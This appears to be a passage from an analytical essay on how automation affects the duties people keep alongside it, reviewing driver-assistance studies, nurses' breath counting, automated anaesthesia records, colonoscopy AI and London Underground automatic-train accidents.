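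Newer products cover much more of the image, so the question may change before anyone answers it. The company Aidoc is testing First Read, an AI system that interprets CT scans and chest X-rays and drafts the whole report, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). With such a system, a broken rib falls under the radiologist's monitoring duty instead of the adjacent duties, because the radiologist has to notice when the draft leaves it out. Williams's co-author Trafton Drew doubted in 2020 that AI would necessarily solve inattentional blindness, because it is only as good as its training and programming. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) gives a reason for his doubt. It describes AI models that, when asked about one kind of finding, leave out dangerous ones they would otherwise have reported.

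## Simulator and road studies of driver assistance

Unlike radiologists, who can return to part of an image before they report on it, drivers who look away at the wrong moment can't go back to see what they missed. Driving is also unusually easy to divide between a person and a machine, because a car can control speed, steer or look out for hazards while the driver does the other two. Ordinary *cruise control* holds a speed the driver sets. *Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) also slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and a *lane-keeping system* steers.

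Many driving experiments test how well people monitor a driver assistance system by measuring how fast they take over when it fails. Others measure the tasks left to the driver while the system is working, such as steering, slowing down for fog or glancing over the shoulder.

### Steering and hazards under adaptive cruise control

Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) had 18 experienced drivers follow another car around a test track. In one condition the drivers kept their own distance, about 2 seconds behind on average. In the other two, adaptive cruise control (ACC) kept the gap at 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. The drivers also searched for numbers as a side task and had to respond whenever the lead car's brake lights came on. With ACC they found more numbers per minute, but they responded more slowly to the brake lights, and their position in the lane varied more.

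Of these three results, only the one about lane position clearly concerns an adjacent duty. ACC brakes by itself when the car ahead slows, so watching for brake lights is largely a way of supervising ACC, and a slower response may be complacency. The number search represents any distraction in the car. Drivers may have steered less steadily because they were looking at the numbers more, in which case ACC harmed their steering only by giving them time for something else. The slower responses and the unsteady steering were both more pronounced in drivers who scored high on a sensation-seeking scale. That would fit the theory of reduced caution if people who enjoy risk use up a margin of safety faster.

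Other experiments disagree about how adaptive cruise control (ACC) affects steering. *Auswirkungen des Fahrens mit Tempomat und ACC auf das Fahrerverhalten* (Vollrath, Briest and Oeltze, 2010), a German report on cruise control and driver behaviour, reviews several of them. In one, a 1998 simulator experiment with 38 drivers, people kept to their lane less precisely with ACC, but they also drove faster (115 km/h against 107 km/h), which could account for the difference. In the first experiment in *Taking the load off* (Young and Stanton, 2004), 14 drivers followed a car at a constant 112 km/h while doing a side task. ACC lowered their mental workload but changed neither their steering nor their side-task performance. This null result may not hold in ordinary traffic, because ACC has little to do when the lead car never changes speed.

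The German review describes a simulator study by Buld and Krüger (2002) in which eight of the 24 drivers used adaptive cruise control (ACC). When the car ahead braked suddenly, nobody using ACC hit it, while five drivers crashed when driving without assistance. When an oncoming car swerved towards the middle of the road, everyone driving without assistance slowed down, but the drivers using ACC did not. ACC could respond to the braking car but not to the oncoming one, so the drivers were safer in the task it automated but less careful in a related one. They were also racing the clock for a prize, which may have made them reluctant to brake unless they had to.

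Nilsson (1995) tested 20 drivers with an adaptive cruise control (ACC) system that could not recognise stationary vehicles, so the driver had to spot them. Drivers hit stationary vehicles four times with ACC and once without it, but five collisions are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

### Slowing down for bends and fog

Cruise control operates the accelerator, but the driver must still choose a safe speed, because the system holds its set speed into a bend or a bank of fog unless the driver intervenes. Vollrath and colleagues tested how well drivers do this in a moving simulator at the German Aerospace Center. Half of their 22 drivers already used cruise control. Each drove the same route of motorway and rural road without assistance, with cruise control and with adaptive cruise control (ACC). They were told to use the systems as much as possible and had them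 switched on about 90% of the time.

On the rural road, drivers began to slow down later with either system.

| Reason to slow down | Average delay with cruise control | Average delay with ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Bend with a 70 km/h limit | About 7 s | About 7 s |
| Bend with an 80 km/h limit | About 4 s | About 4 s |
| Fog | About 5 s (not statistically reliable) | About 8 s |

A car at 100 km/h, the usual limit on that road, covers about 220 metres in 8 seconds. In the fog, drivers averaged 66 km/h with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and a little under 60 km/h with cruise control or no assistance. Their lowest speed was 55 km/h with ACC and 46 km/h without assistance.

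Vollrath and colleagues interpret the delay as a loss of awareness, in which drivers first have to realise that the system will not slow the car. That is plausible, but the drivers may have noticed the bend in good time and chosen to act later. People driving by hand began slowing before they reached the speed limit sign. At the 80 km/h bend, those using a system began at the sign, which is late only compared with driving by hand. Drivers with a system were also slower to speed up again when the limit ended after the bend, which is not dangerous. The instruction to keep the systems on may have encouraged drivers to leave the set speed alone for as long as they could. On the motorway, the systems made no reliable difference to when people slowed for a new limit.

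Assistance also had benefits in this experiment. On stretches of motorway with a speed limit, drivers broke it between 60% and 80% of the time without assistance, and 35% to 60% with it. Unlike Rudin-Brown and Parker's drivers, they did no more of a visual search task when a system controlled their speed. The search task made their steering worse, but by a similar amount in all three conditions. However, drivers with a system slowed down less while searching than those without one, so they made less allowance for their own distraction.

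Young and Stanton point out that ordinary cruise control mainly rests the driver's foot, whereas adaptive cruise control (ACC) also takes over judgements such as how fast the car is closing on the one in front. If relief from thinking made drivers respond late, ACC should have delayed them more. But the two systems had much the same effect in the bends, and ACC looked worse only in the fog. The delay may therefore have a simpler cause that both systems share. A driver using either one has to decide to start adjusting the speed, whereas a driver with a foot on the accelerator is already doing so from moment to moment.

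### Whether the car steers or controls the speed

The drivers in Vollrath's experiment were still steering, so they still had to look at the road. In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when the car steers instead. They used a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, with a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome. Forty-nine drivers covered the same 55 miles of simulated motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. The first drive was manual. In the second, ACC controlled the speed for 25 of the drivers, and a lane-keeping system steered for the other 24. In the third, the car controlled both speed and steering for everyone.

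The drivers could bring magazines, snacks, puzzles, make-up or a DVD and use them whenever they felt comfortable. The researchers told the drivers that the systems were completely reliable but that they should take as much care as on a real road.

| Measure | Drive | Speed automated first | Steering automated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the journey with a DVD running | Manual | 3.5% | 1.6% |
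| | One task automated | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| | Both automated | 23.1% | 43.7% |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Manual | 83.3 | 81.2 |
| | One task automated | 78.0 | 74.0 |
| | Both automated | 76.2 | 75.0 |

Drivers played a DVD for less than two minutes on average when only speed was automated, about the same as in manual driving, but for about eight minutes when only steering was automated.

Carsten and colleagues explain this by what each task requires a driver to see. On a motorway with no one close in front, holding a speed mostly means correcting small errors after they happen. Steering requires watching the road ahead, and a car that drifts can leave its lane within seconds. In one earlier study of bends, drivers stayed at least 2.5 to 2.9 seconds away from crossing a lane marking. Drivers who have to steer therefore can't look away for long and, as a side benefit, will probably see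 a stopped lorry or a person on the road. This theory of lost side benefits suggests that automating steering is more likely to weaken a driver's lookout for hazards than automating speed is.

The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks in the table. The two groups' DVD use during the second drive did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.09), and the eye-tracking results fit the explanation less well than the DVD use does. Drivers looked at the road ahead less when either task was automated, and the drop was roughly as large for those who were still steering. Some of their glances elsewhere could have been useful, because the researchers counted the mirrors and passing traffic as separate regions, and the region to the left also included the DVD screen.

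The fixed order of the drives is another weakness. By the third drive, people had already spent an hour and a half on the same road. Boredom could explain some of the increase in DVD use between drives, though it can't easily explain the gap between the groups, who had driven equally far. The other traffic never did anything that required a response, so the experiment shows where people put their attention but not whether they would have missed a hazard.

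Young and Stanton had found in 1997, according to Carsten and colleagues, that ACC left a driver's workload about the same as manual driving, that automatic steering reduced it, and that the two together reduced it most. They measured workload partly by how well drivers did a side task. So relief from steering gave drivers the most attention to spare in both laboratories. In Young and Stanton's experiment it went to the side task that the researchers had provided, and in Leeds much of it went to films. The volunteers in the multitasking experiments, who had no DVD player, could hardly have shown this. (Young and Stanton's simulator also stood still, which makes steering harder than it is in a car, so they may have overstated how much attention steering takes up.)

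A falling heart rate is consistent with underload, but people also relax as they get used to a simulator. Testing Young and Stanton's theory that attentional capacity shrinks would require measuring how well drivers used each glance at the road, which the Leeds experiment did not do.

### Automatic gearboxes

An automatic gearbox also takes over part of driving, and it has a much better record. Changing gear by hand takes attention but, unlike steering, gives the driver no reason to look ahead. Automating it should free attention without making the driver watch the road less.

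Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) compared manual and automatic cars on city-centre streets that required frequent gear changes. They scored how many road signs drivers detected and later remembered. Novices detected fewer signs when they changed gear themselves, but the type of gearbox made no difference for experienced drivers. The theory of freed capacity predicts both results, since a learner in city traffic has no attention to spare and a practised driver changes gear almost without thinking. The results also match the early multitasking experiment in which the benefit of automated tracking faded with practice.

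Automatic gears may help drivers again in old age. Piersma and de Waard (2014), in *Shifting from manual to automatic gear when growing old*, cite a 2012 study by Selander and colleagues in which drivers aged 70 to 90 made fewer errors with automatic gears. In their own experiment, Piersma and de Waard tested 20 drivers with an average age of about 23 and 16 with an average of about 73 in a fixed simulator. Everyone drove with both gearboxes, and half of each age group started with the manual one.

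Piersma and de Waard found no reliable difference in how much people swerved with manual and automatic gears. Older drivers had more collisions than young ones with manual gears, but the two groups did not differ reliably with automatic gears. The researchers conclude that older drivers should switch to automatics, but finding an age gap only with manual gears doesn't show that the older drivers themselves did better with automatic ones.

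They also report that people crossed the centre line significantly more often with manual gears. However, the form of the statistical test suggests that it assessed whether people who often crossed the line with one gearbox also did so with the other, rather than whether crossings were more frequent with manual gears. The test that found no overall difference in collisions appears to have the same problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against automatic gearboxes, and most of the case for them rests on Shinar's findings on novices and Selander's on older drivers.

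### Recorded behaviour on real roads

People in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them. Field tests avoid this problem by lending people a car for their everyday journeys. Vollrath and colleagues review three American field tests.

Sayer and colleagues (2005) studied 66 drivers for four weeks each, with adaptive cruise control (ACC) switched off for the first week. They sampled video from inside the cars and found that drivers did more things other than driving once ACC was available. Most of the increase was in conversation, and the drivers said they had been explaining the new system to their passengers. The researchers concluded that ACC did not make people take up more side activities, though the explanation for the increase came from the drivers themselves.

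In a 2005 test for the US road safety agency NHTSA, 96 drivers spent a week without adaptive cruise control (ACC) and then had access to it. With ACC they left larger gaps, changed lanes less and reacted faster, although they did more side activities at first. These results are better than those of most simulator studies. However, the test had no control group, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to an unfamiliar car. Drivers also choose when to switch ACC on, so comparing driving with and without it can mean comparing quiet motorways with difficult junctions.

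In the largest of the three by number of drivers, Fancher and colleagues (1998) lent cars to 108 people, who drove about 114,000 miles. Some said they had occasionally turned to other activities while using ACC. Nobody had a collision, but only about 35,000 of those miles were driven with ACC, too few to show whether it was safe. If people normally crash once every 500,000 miles and ACC tripled that rate, the expected number of crashes with ACC would have been about 0.2, and the most likely outcome would still have been no crashes.

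In all three tests, the driver still steered. The tests therefore can't show how people behave when the car also steers, as it did when the Leeds drivers turned to their DVDs.

### Blind-spot monitors and the look over the shoulder

A blind-spot monitor warns of a vehicle beside or just behind the car, where the mirrors don't show it. Drivers are still supposed to look over their shoulder before changing lanes. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018), an American research body, 30% of people whose cars had a monitor said they at least sometimes relied on it enough to change lanes without looking over their shoulder. Among owners of cars that warn of traffic crossing behind them, 25% said they at least sometimes reversed without looking over their shoulder. Of those with adaptive cruise control (ACC), 29% said they at least occasionally felt comfortable doing other things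 while using it.

Skipping the look is partly complacency, because the monitor is meant to detect the same cars the driver would look for. But one glance can serve two duties, as it does for the train operator looking through the windscreen. Looking back before reversing may also reveal a child behind the car, whom a cross-traffic warning is not meant to detect. Drivers who misunderstand a monitor's limits won't know which checks they still have to make. According to AAA's *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2018), which reports on the same research, nearly 80% of owners of blind-spot monitors were unaware of the monitors' limitations or overestimated what they could detect. Such misunderstanding is common here, though there was little reason to expect it with seat belts and helmets.

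These figures are a limited measure of behaviour. For *Vehicle Owners’ Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) invited 10,000 owners by post, and 1,380 responded. Each answered questions about no more than three of the technologies in their car. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they don't always look, and others may not know how often they fail to. "At least sometimes" covers both a driver who didn't look twice in a year and one who never looks. Drivers without monitors also sometimes fail to look, so the 30% doesn't show how much the monitor changed what drivers do. Filming the same drivers' heads with and without the monitor would show this.

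Even a large drop in shoulder checks does not necessarily cause more crashes, because the monitor also detects cars that drivers overlook. To illustrate with invented numbers, a car is in the blind spot in 990 of 1,000 lane changes and a cyclist in the other 10. Drivers who look miss the car or cyclist 5% of the time. The monitor detects 90% of the cars and none of the cyclists. Drivers always heed its warnings, but having it leads them to skip the shoulder check in one lane change out of ten.

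| In the blind spot | Missed without the monitor | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 990 cars | 49.5 | 14.4 |
| 10 cyclists | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All | 50 | 15.8 |

The number of missed road users falls by two-thirds overall, but the number of missed cyclists nearly triples. On these numbers the monitor is well worth having, and a count of all lane-change crashes would correctly show a large benefit. Only a separate count for cyclists would show that drivers had become worse at looking for them, the part of the check that is not automated.

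## Observations in hospital wards and operating rooms

Nurses on ordinary wards regularly measure each patient's vital signs: pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and, in many hospitals, blood oxygen saturation. In the 1990s hospitals began to bring in bedside machines that take most of these readings at the press of a button, but nurses still had to count breaths by watching the patient's chest. In operating rooms, a different machine took over writing down the patient's readings, while the anaesthetist still had to watch the patient. Critics feared that staff in both places would do the remaining duty worse.

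### Why the breathing count matters

People breathe faster and deeper when their blood holds too little oxygen, too much carbon dioxide or too much acid. Breathing rate can therefore rise in an abdominal illness or a severe infection as well as in lung disease. In *Respiratory rate*, Cretikos, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) review studies of breathing rate as a warning sign. In one, a rate above 27 breaths a minute was the most important predictor of cardiac arrest on hospital wards. In another, just over half of the ward patients who suffered a crisis such as a cardiac arrest had been breathing faster than 24 times a minute. Staff could have identified them up to 24 hours earlier, and fewer than 5% of the other patients would have met the same threshold. A slow rate can also be a warning, because opiate painkillers depress breathing.

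A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen saturation, can't replace counting a patient's breaths, because it doesn't show whether the patient is breathing enough to clear carbon dioxide. Cretikos and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56% of nurses knew that it doesn't measure whether breathing is adequate. *Pulse oximetry and the enduring neglect of respiratory rate assessment*, a commentary, suggests that poor understanding may lead nurses to value oxygen saturation more than breathing rate. If so, these nurses resemble the car owners who overestimate what a blind-spot monitor can detect.

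### How often nurses miss it

Breathing rate is the vital sign most often missing from hospital records, even for patients whose main illness is in the lungs, according to *A review of the literature on the accuracy, strengths, and limitations* of ways to measure it. In *An investigation into what influences nurses' practice to not take and record respiratory rate*, Garton (2012) describes an audit she made while introducing an early warning score at a New Zealand health board. The score converts a patient's vital signs into points that determine when the nurse should call for help. Breathing rate was missing from 54% of the charts she audited.

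Breathing rate can be compared with other observations in two African studies. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* covers 405 Kenyan patients in the 24 hours before they deteriorated or died. *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards* covers 114 South African patients in the first eight hours after surgery. Half of these 114 were on wards randomly assigned to receive a new chart with an early warning score.

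| Observation | No record: Kenya | No record: South Africa, usual chart | No record: South Africa, new chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 70% | 96% | 53% |
| Level of consciousness | 88% | 35% | 21% |
| Oxygen saturation | 29% | 96% | 88% |
| Temperature | 28% | 5% | 4% |
| Pulse or heart rate | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Blood pressure | 11% | 0% | 0% |

If nurses neglected whatever a machine did not measure, breathing rate and level of consciousness should have the most gaps in the records, and oxygen saturation should have few. The Kenyan figures fit that pattern, but nurses in South Africa recorded the level of consciousness for most patients and oxygen saturation for hardly any. They also recorded urine output, which no bedside monitor measures, for at least 86% of patients, whichever chart they used. The figures are only a rough test of the idea, because a ward with too few oximeters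 would also have few oxygen readings.

Gaps are common in the other vital signs too. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, covers eleven papers on monitoring patients who might deteriorate, all of which reported missing measurements. In one study of five hospitals, only 17% of patients had complete notes and vital signs after major surgery. Missing breathing rates may therefore be partly due to a ward being short of time for everything.

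### What nurses say

Garton interviewed ten nurses from three New Zealand hospitals by telephone. Three said they always counted breaths when a count was due, and all three worked in areas that used an early warning score. The other seven estimated that they counted 70% to 95% of the time. They said they skipped the count for patients who looked well, had been in hospital for a long time or were chatting to them. One nurse had also seen counts missed when a patient on strong painkillers needed readings every five or ten minutes, a time when slow breathing is a particular danger.

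Several of the nurses' reasons had nothing to do with machines. Good practice is to count breaths for a full minute, but other patients, call bells and doctors interrupted them. Patients also tended to start talking when they saw a nurse standing still beside them. Experienced nurses thought they would notice by eye if someone was struggling to breathe.

Other comments did point to the equipment. One nurse thought her colleagues missed the breath count because "the machine does not do respiratory rate". Another said that nurses could press a button for the other readings, but to count breaths they had to stop and watch the patient while pretending not to.

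Nurses used to find it easier to hide that they were counting a patient's breaths. People breathe differently when they know someone is counting, so nurses would take the pulse at the wrist and keep holding it while they counted breaths, and the patient assumed they were still taking the pulse. Now a machine measures the pulse, blood pressure and temperature in 10 to 15 seconds, and the nurse need not touch the patient. Nurses have therefore lost a way to hide the count and a reason to stand at the bedside. Garton adds that taking the pulse by hand also let them feel whether the skin was cold and whether the pulse was irregular.

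### Whether the machines are to blame

Garton began her research believing that electronic equipment was a barrier to counting breaths. She came to think its effect was limited, because nurses seemed to have recorded breathing rate poorly before the machines arrived. She still recommended removing the machines from wards, partly because they had led nurses to stop using touch. Ansell, Meyer and Thompson (2014), in *Why don't nurses consistently take patient respiratory rates?*, similarly found that the reasons for missed counts were complex and "not always associated with the introduction of technology". They named time pressure, interruptions and the judgement of experienced nurses. Their article appears to draw on Garton's ten interviews, so it is not separate support.

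The claim that nurses were already neglecting the count is uncertain. Early studies found poor recording, but Garton points out that they include no information on whether the wards had electronic equipment. Early warning scores, which prompted hospitals to check their charts, arrived at about the same time as the machines. There may be no good record of what nurses did before either was introduced.

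*Factors associated with the frequency of respiratory rate measurement by hospital nurses*, a survey of 592 nurses in nine hospitals, gives some support to both explanations. Nurses who found counting breaths inconvenient had 0.41 times the odds of measuring respiratory rate frequently. Those who considered it important had 2.24 times the odds, and those who had been taught about it had 2.26 times. Automation could cause the inconvenience, since a minute of counting feels longer beside readings that take 15 seconds. But the nurses were surveyed only once, and those who seldom count may find it inconvenient because they are out of the habit.

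There appears to be no published comparison of how often nurses count breaths on wards with and without automatic monitors. Some studies come close but measure something else:

- A hospital trust in Salford, England, gave up electronic observations and put a manual blood pressure device beside every bed. HSJ, a British magazine for health managers, reported that this had contributed to a 30% fall in unexpected cardiac arrests. The trust made other changes as well, and a fall in cardiac arrests does not show that nurses counted more breaths.
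- *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* describes a ward where, from May 2020, pulse, blood pressure and temperature went straight into the electronic record while nurses still typed in the breathing rate. The researchers timed how quickly readings reached the record and how soon a response team examined the patient. Neither time shows how carefully nurses had counted.
- *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* tested monitors that ask the nurse to enter a breathing rate. A change in counting could then come from the automation or from the reminder.

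The missing study would be fairly easy to run. If nurses counted breaths in 60% of observation sets when they took the pulse by hand and in 50% when a machine took it, detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 390 sets in each condition. A 30-bed ward that checks patients four times a day produces that many in a little over three days, whereas the equivalent study of falls onto the Jubilee line would take decades. The researchers would need many wards, because nurses who work together share habits, but they would not have to stage any events.

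There is better evidence on what makes nurses record a breathing rate. Cretikos and colleagues report that after one hospital introduced an early warning score and new charts, the share of ward patients with at least one rate recorded a day rose from 30% to 90% within a year. In the South African trial, the new chart raised the share from 3.5% to 47.4%, although staff used it for only 36 of the 57 patients who should have had one. Neither change required removing any machines, so machines don't make the neglect inevitable, though they may have helped to cause it.

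### Numbers that nobody counted

A fuller chart does not always mean that nurses are counting breaths more often. Three of the nurses in Garton's interviews admitted to estimating the rate, and one said she had written 16 for patients who showed no visible sign of trouble. Others had seen colleagues who did not own a watch record a rate. In interviews with 17 nursing staff, *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* found that staff sometimes secretly omitted observations after managers began to monitor compliance. Researchers who rely on charts may therefore underestimate how often nurses skip the count and overestimate how much a new chart helps.

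The nurse researcher Tracy Flenady told HealthTimes about being on a team that resuscitated a man whose vital signs had looked normal all night. His regular medication could explain why most of them had not changed, and she thought breathing rate was the only one that would have given reliable warning. The chart showed a normal breathing rate throughout, but no machine had recorded it, and she could not tell whether anyone had counted his breaths.

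Counting breaths for less than a minute can also hide a problem, even when nurses record the result honestly. Most of the nurses in Garton's study counted for 15 or 30 seconds and multiplied. A patient who takes 26 breaths a minute takes six or seven in 15 seconds, so the nurse would write down 24 or 28. Cretikos and colleagues recommend more frequent measurements above 20 and an immediate medical review above 27. The same patient could therefore get either more frequent measurements or an immediate review, depending on when the nurse started counting.

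Machines have begun to take over breath counting too. Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025) compared nurses' counts with automated ones in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*. On a ward that relies on such a device, counting breaths is no longer an adjacent duty, and the nurse has a monitoring duty to notice when the device is wrong.

### Automatic records in anaesthesia

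Anaesthetists have traditionally written down the patient's vital signs throughout an operation. When computers began to do this, the writing was the automated task and attention to the patient was the adjacent duty. In 1986 a doctor named Noel warned that anaesthetists might become less attentive to the patient's condition if they no longer had to scan the readings and write them down. The theory of lost side benefits also predicts this. The theory of freed capacity predicts the opposite, because writing the record takes time that an anaesthetist could spend watching the patient.

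*“Vigilance” Discussed by ASA Panel* (Edsall, 1993) describes a panel on vigilance at the 1992 meeting of the American Society of Anesthesiologists. Speakers warned of complacency as automation becomes more reliable, but one cited a preliminary study in which automatic records seemed to improve vigilance while the patient was being anesthetized. Researchers then tested in several ways how automation affects vigilance.

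In *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time* (1995), Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues filmed anaesthetists during 66 operations, 37 with handwritten records and 29 with automatic ones. In 55 of the operations, a doctor walked in unannounced, had the anaesthetist turn away from the monitors and asked for the current values of eight readings, such as the patient's heart rate. This comes close to testing Noel's fear directly, because someone who writes the numbers down ought to remember them better. The type of record made no significant difference to how many answers were close enough to be clinically acceptable.

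Automatic record-keeping also saved the anaesthetists little time. They spent 14.1% of the operation on handwritten records and 12.4% on automatic ones, a difference of about three minutes in a three-hour operation. Allard and colleagues blame poor design, which left anaesthetists dealing with the machine instead of writing. Because so little time was saved, the experiment was a weak test of whether relief from the task helps people watch the patient, though a better one of whether they need to write to know the patient's condition.

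In *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution* (1997), Weinger, Herndon and Gaba studied 20 heart operations, choosing the type of record at random. They timed trainee anaesthetists' responses to an alarm light that came on unpredictably. Once the breathing tube was in, trainees with electronic records spent less time on the record and more time watching the monitors and talking to the senior doctor. Their response times and workload were about the same as those of trainees without electronic records.

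The alarm light was sensitive enough to show other differences. Trainees took 57 seconds to respond before the breathing tube was in and 31 seconds afterwards, when they had less to do. They were also slower while using an ultrasound probe to examine the heart. But with only ten operations for each type of record, the study could have missed a modest effect of automation. It also casts doubt on Edsall's preliminary finding. Anaesthetists wrote by hand before the tube was in during only four of the 20 operations, so automatic records could save them little work at that stage.

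Loeb instead timed how quickly trainees noticed an abnormal value in a made-up reading on a monitor. They did no worse when an assistant kept the record for them. One criticism, which also applies to Weinger's alarm light, was that trainees had no medical reason to watch a number unrelated to the patient. Loeb (1995), in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*, therefore tested ten trainees with two signals, the number 10 on a meaningless display and an impossible blood pressure of 444 on the real one. Response times to the meaningless signal varied with how much trainees looked at the monitor, while response times to the blood pressure varied with how busy they felt. The two tests evidently measured different things, and Loeb thought the clinically relevant signal might be the better indicator of vigilance.

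Later studies used tasks closer to the anaesthetist's real work. Davis, Green and colleagues (2012), in *Anesthesia recordkeeping*, asked 214 nurse anaesthetists to recall ten facts about an operation in progress, including the patient's highest and lowest heart rate and lowest oxygen saturation. Those with computerised records were as accurate as those who wrote by hand. This is the largest of the comparisons, but two of the four hospitals used computers and two used paper, so differences between the hospitals could have hidden an effect.

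In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* (2020), Tse, Li and colleagues randomly assigned 20 anaesthetists in Hong Kong to automatic or manual record keeping during a simulated 45-minute leg amputation. The anaesthetists had to notice the sound of the surgeon's suction tube, which can indicate blood loss. Both groups detected 56.7% of the sounds. Those with automatic records rated their workload lower (34 against 47 out of 100), spent less of their time on record keeping and produced more complete records.

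The identical averages do not rule out an effect, because scores varied so much from person to person that the true difference could be about 30 percentage points in either direction. The anaesthetists normally used automatic records and had to relearn how to keep one by hand for the experiment, which may have distracted the manual group and hidden a benefit of writing the record. Tse and colleagues add that their simulated patient had several problems in 45 minutes, and that complacency might appear in the many operations where nothing goes wrong.

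Each of these studies has a different weakness, but none found the harm that Noel expected, so a large loss of attention is unlikely, at least in operations like these. The studies also give little sign that anaesthetists became more vigilant, even when they had more time to watch the monitors.

### Why the two duties may differ

An anaesthetist has many reasons to look at the monitors besides filling in a chart. Watching the patient is the main part of the job, there is only one patient, and a change in the readings may require action within minutes. Writing down the readings may also have helped less than Noel supposed, if anaesthetists can copy numbers without taking them in, as Bainbridge's control-room operators did. A ward nurse has several patients, and the breathing count depended more on the nurse already being at the bedside to take the pulse by hand. On this account, automation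 does most harm to a check that had no firm place of its own in the routine.

The difference could also be due to weaker evidence from the wards. Researchers compared anaesthetists with and without automatic records, but they have not made a similar comparison for nurses counting patients' breaths. Such a comparison might also find no effect.

AI systems now automate another kind of medical record by listening to consultations and drafting the doctor's notes. Time saved on notes would not by itself show that doctors notice more about their patients. Weinger's trainees had more time to watch the monitors but responded no faster to the light, and Allard's anaesthetists spent much of the time they saved on the machine. A useful trial would measure whether doctors notice details such as a symptom the patient mentions only in passing.

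### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Some anaesthetists in Hong Kong had to relearn handwritten records, which is a separate issue because it concerns skill in the automated task itself. The best-known recent evidence on this is the 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by about a fifth after AI became routine. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of the fall.

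The study measured how well doctors found adenomas, the task the AI assists with, when the AI was off. The equivalent on a ward would be to ask nurses to take a pulse by hand after years of relying on a monitor. To study an endoscopist's adjacent duties, researchers would leave the AI on and count how often the doctor noticed inflammation or a change in the patient's condition. Practice without AI might restore a doctor's skill at spotting polyps, but lack of skill does not explain most of the missed breathing counts. All ten nurses in Garton's study had learned to count breaths in training, and those who skipped the count usually did so because they were busy or thought the patient looked well.

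## Accident investigations on automated trains and aircraft

The train operators in several recent London Underground accidents had learned the checks that failed, just as the nurses who skipped the breathing count had. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed what each operator could see and what each one did, often to the second. In the first accidents described here, automatic train operation (ATO) was controlling speed correctly, so the failures were in the work left to people.

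### Four trains at Stratford

On the afternoon of 26 December 2023, 72-year-old Brian Mitchell got off a Jubilee line train at Stratford and sat on a platform bench for 48 minutes. When he stood up, he stumbled forwards and fell onto the track. His blood alcohol was more than three times the legal driving limit. He tried to climb back onto the platform, then lay down beside the nearest rail. According to RAIB, a train under automatic train operation (ATO) struck him about five and a half minutes after he fell, and three more arriving trains, also under ATO, ran over the place where he lay.

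| Arriving train | What the operator saw | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| First | A colleague and a bag on the platform | Let the train stop normally |
| Second | Two members of staff on the platform | Let the train stop normally |
| Third | What looked like an inflatable doll on the track | Let the train stop normally; rang the control room more than five minutes later |
| Fourth | A body on the track | "Froze" and let the train stop normally |

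Only the first two operators did not see him. The third saw him but did not realise he was a person, partly because another train had just left and the operator assumed that staff would have stopped the service in an emergency. The fourth recognised a body but did not brake. Poor attention could explain why the first two missed him, but not why the fourth failed to act.

To find out whether the first operator could have seen Mitchell, RAIB put a dark blue object 1.85 metres long in the same place and had an operator approach it under ATO at about 30 km/h. The operator first saw it from about 112 metres away. The train needed about 40 metres to stop, including time for the operator to decide. The operator therefore had about 72 metres, or nearly nine seconds at that speed, to begin reacting and still stop before reaching the object.

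The first operator had less chance of avoiding the collision than the figure of nine seconds suggests. The operator in the reconstruction knew there was an object to find, but recognised it as a danger only from about 40 metres, the last point at which braking would have worked. Someone who expected an empty track might have recognised it too late. Transport for London, London Underground's parent body, stresses in its reply to the coroner, *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), that investigators did not conclude that the first collision was probably avoidable.

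### Why ATO might have mattered

RAIB gives two possible reasons why the first operator did not see Mitchell. ATO may have reduced the operator's attention, or the colleague on the platform may have distracted the operator. The colleague was waiting to take the train out again and was looking into Mitchell's bag.

The most specific argument about ATO is that operators no longer need to look ahead to the stopping point, so driving no longer draws their eyes back from a colleague on the platform. If so, ATO removes a side benefit of manual driving. But this is inferred from how the two ways of driving differ, because the train had no forward-facing camera and the station's cameras did not show where operators were looking.

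RAIB also cites research on underload, including Young and Stanton's, to argue that repetitive work with little to do lowers alertness. The first operator had been working for about two hours since a meal break, but the investigators had no measure of the operator's alertness.

The inspectors had better evidence that ATO lets operators do other things. In their January 2024 survey of 34 operators at Stratford, three were putting on coats or a backpack, and a fourth was standing at the cab door, away from the controls. Overall, ten operators were sitting and 21 were standing, which the rules allow, and the inspectors could not tell for the other three. A former operator told RAIB that colleagues often got ready to leave before the train had stopped at the end of a line. At Waterloo and West Ham, where Jubilee line trains continue, almost all operators stayed in their seats. ATO allowed operators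 to get ready early, but they did so because they were reaching the end of the line.

In the February repeat at Stratford and High Barnet, nobody was putting on a coat or bag, and most operators were looking forwards. If they did so because they had heard about the investigation, they could evidently watch the track under ATO when they had a reason to, which suggests that looking away earlier came more from habit than from a loss of capacity. However, an operator who is looking forwards may still not notice someone, and none of the operators in the accident said they had been getting ready to leave.

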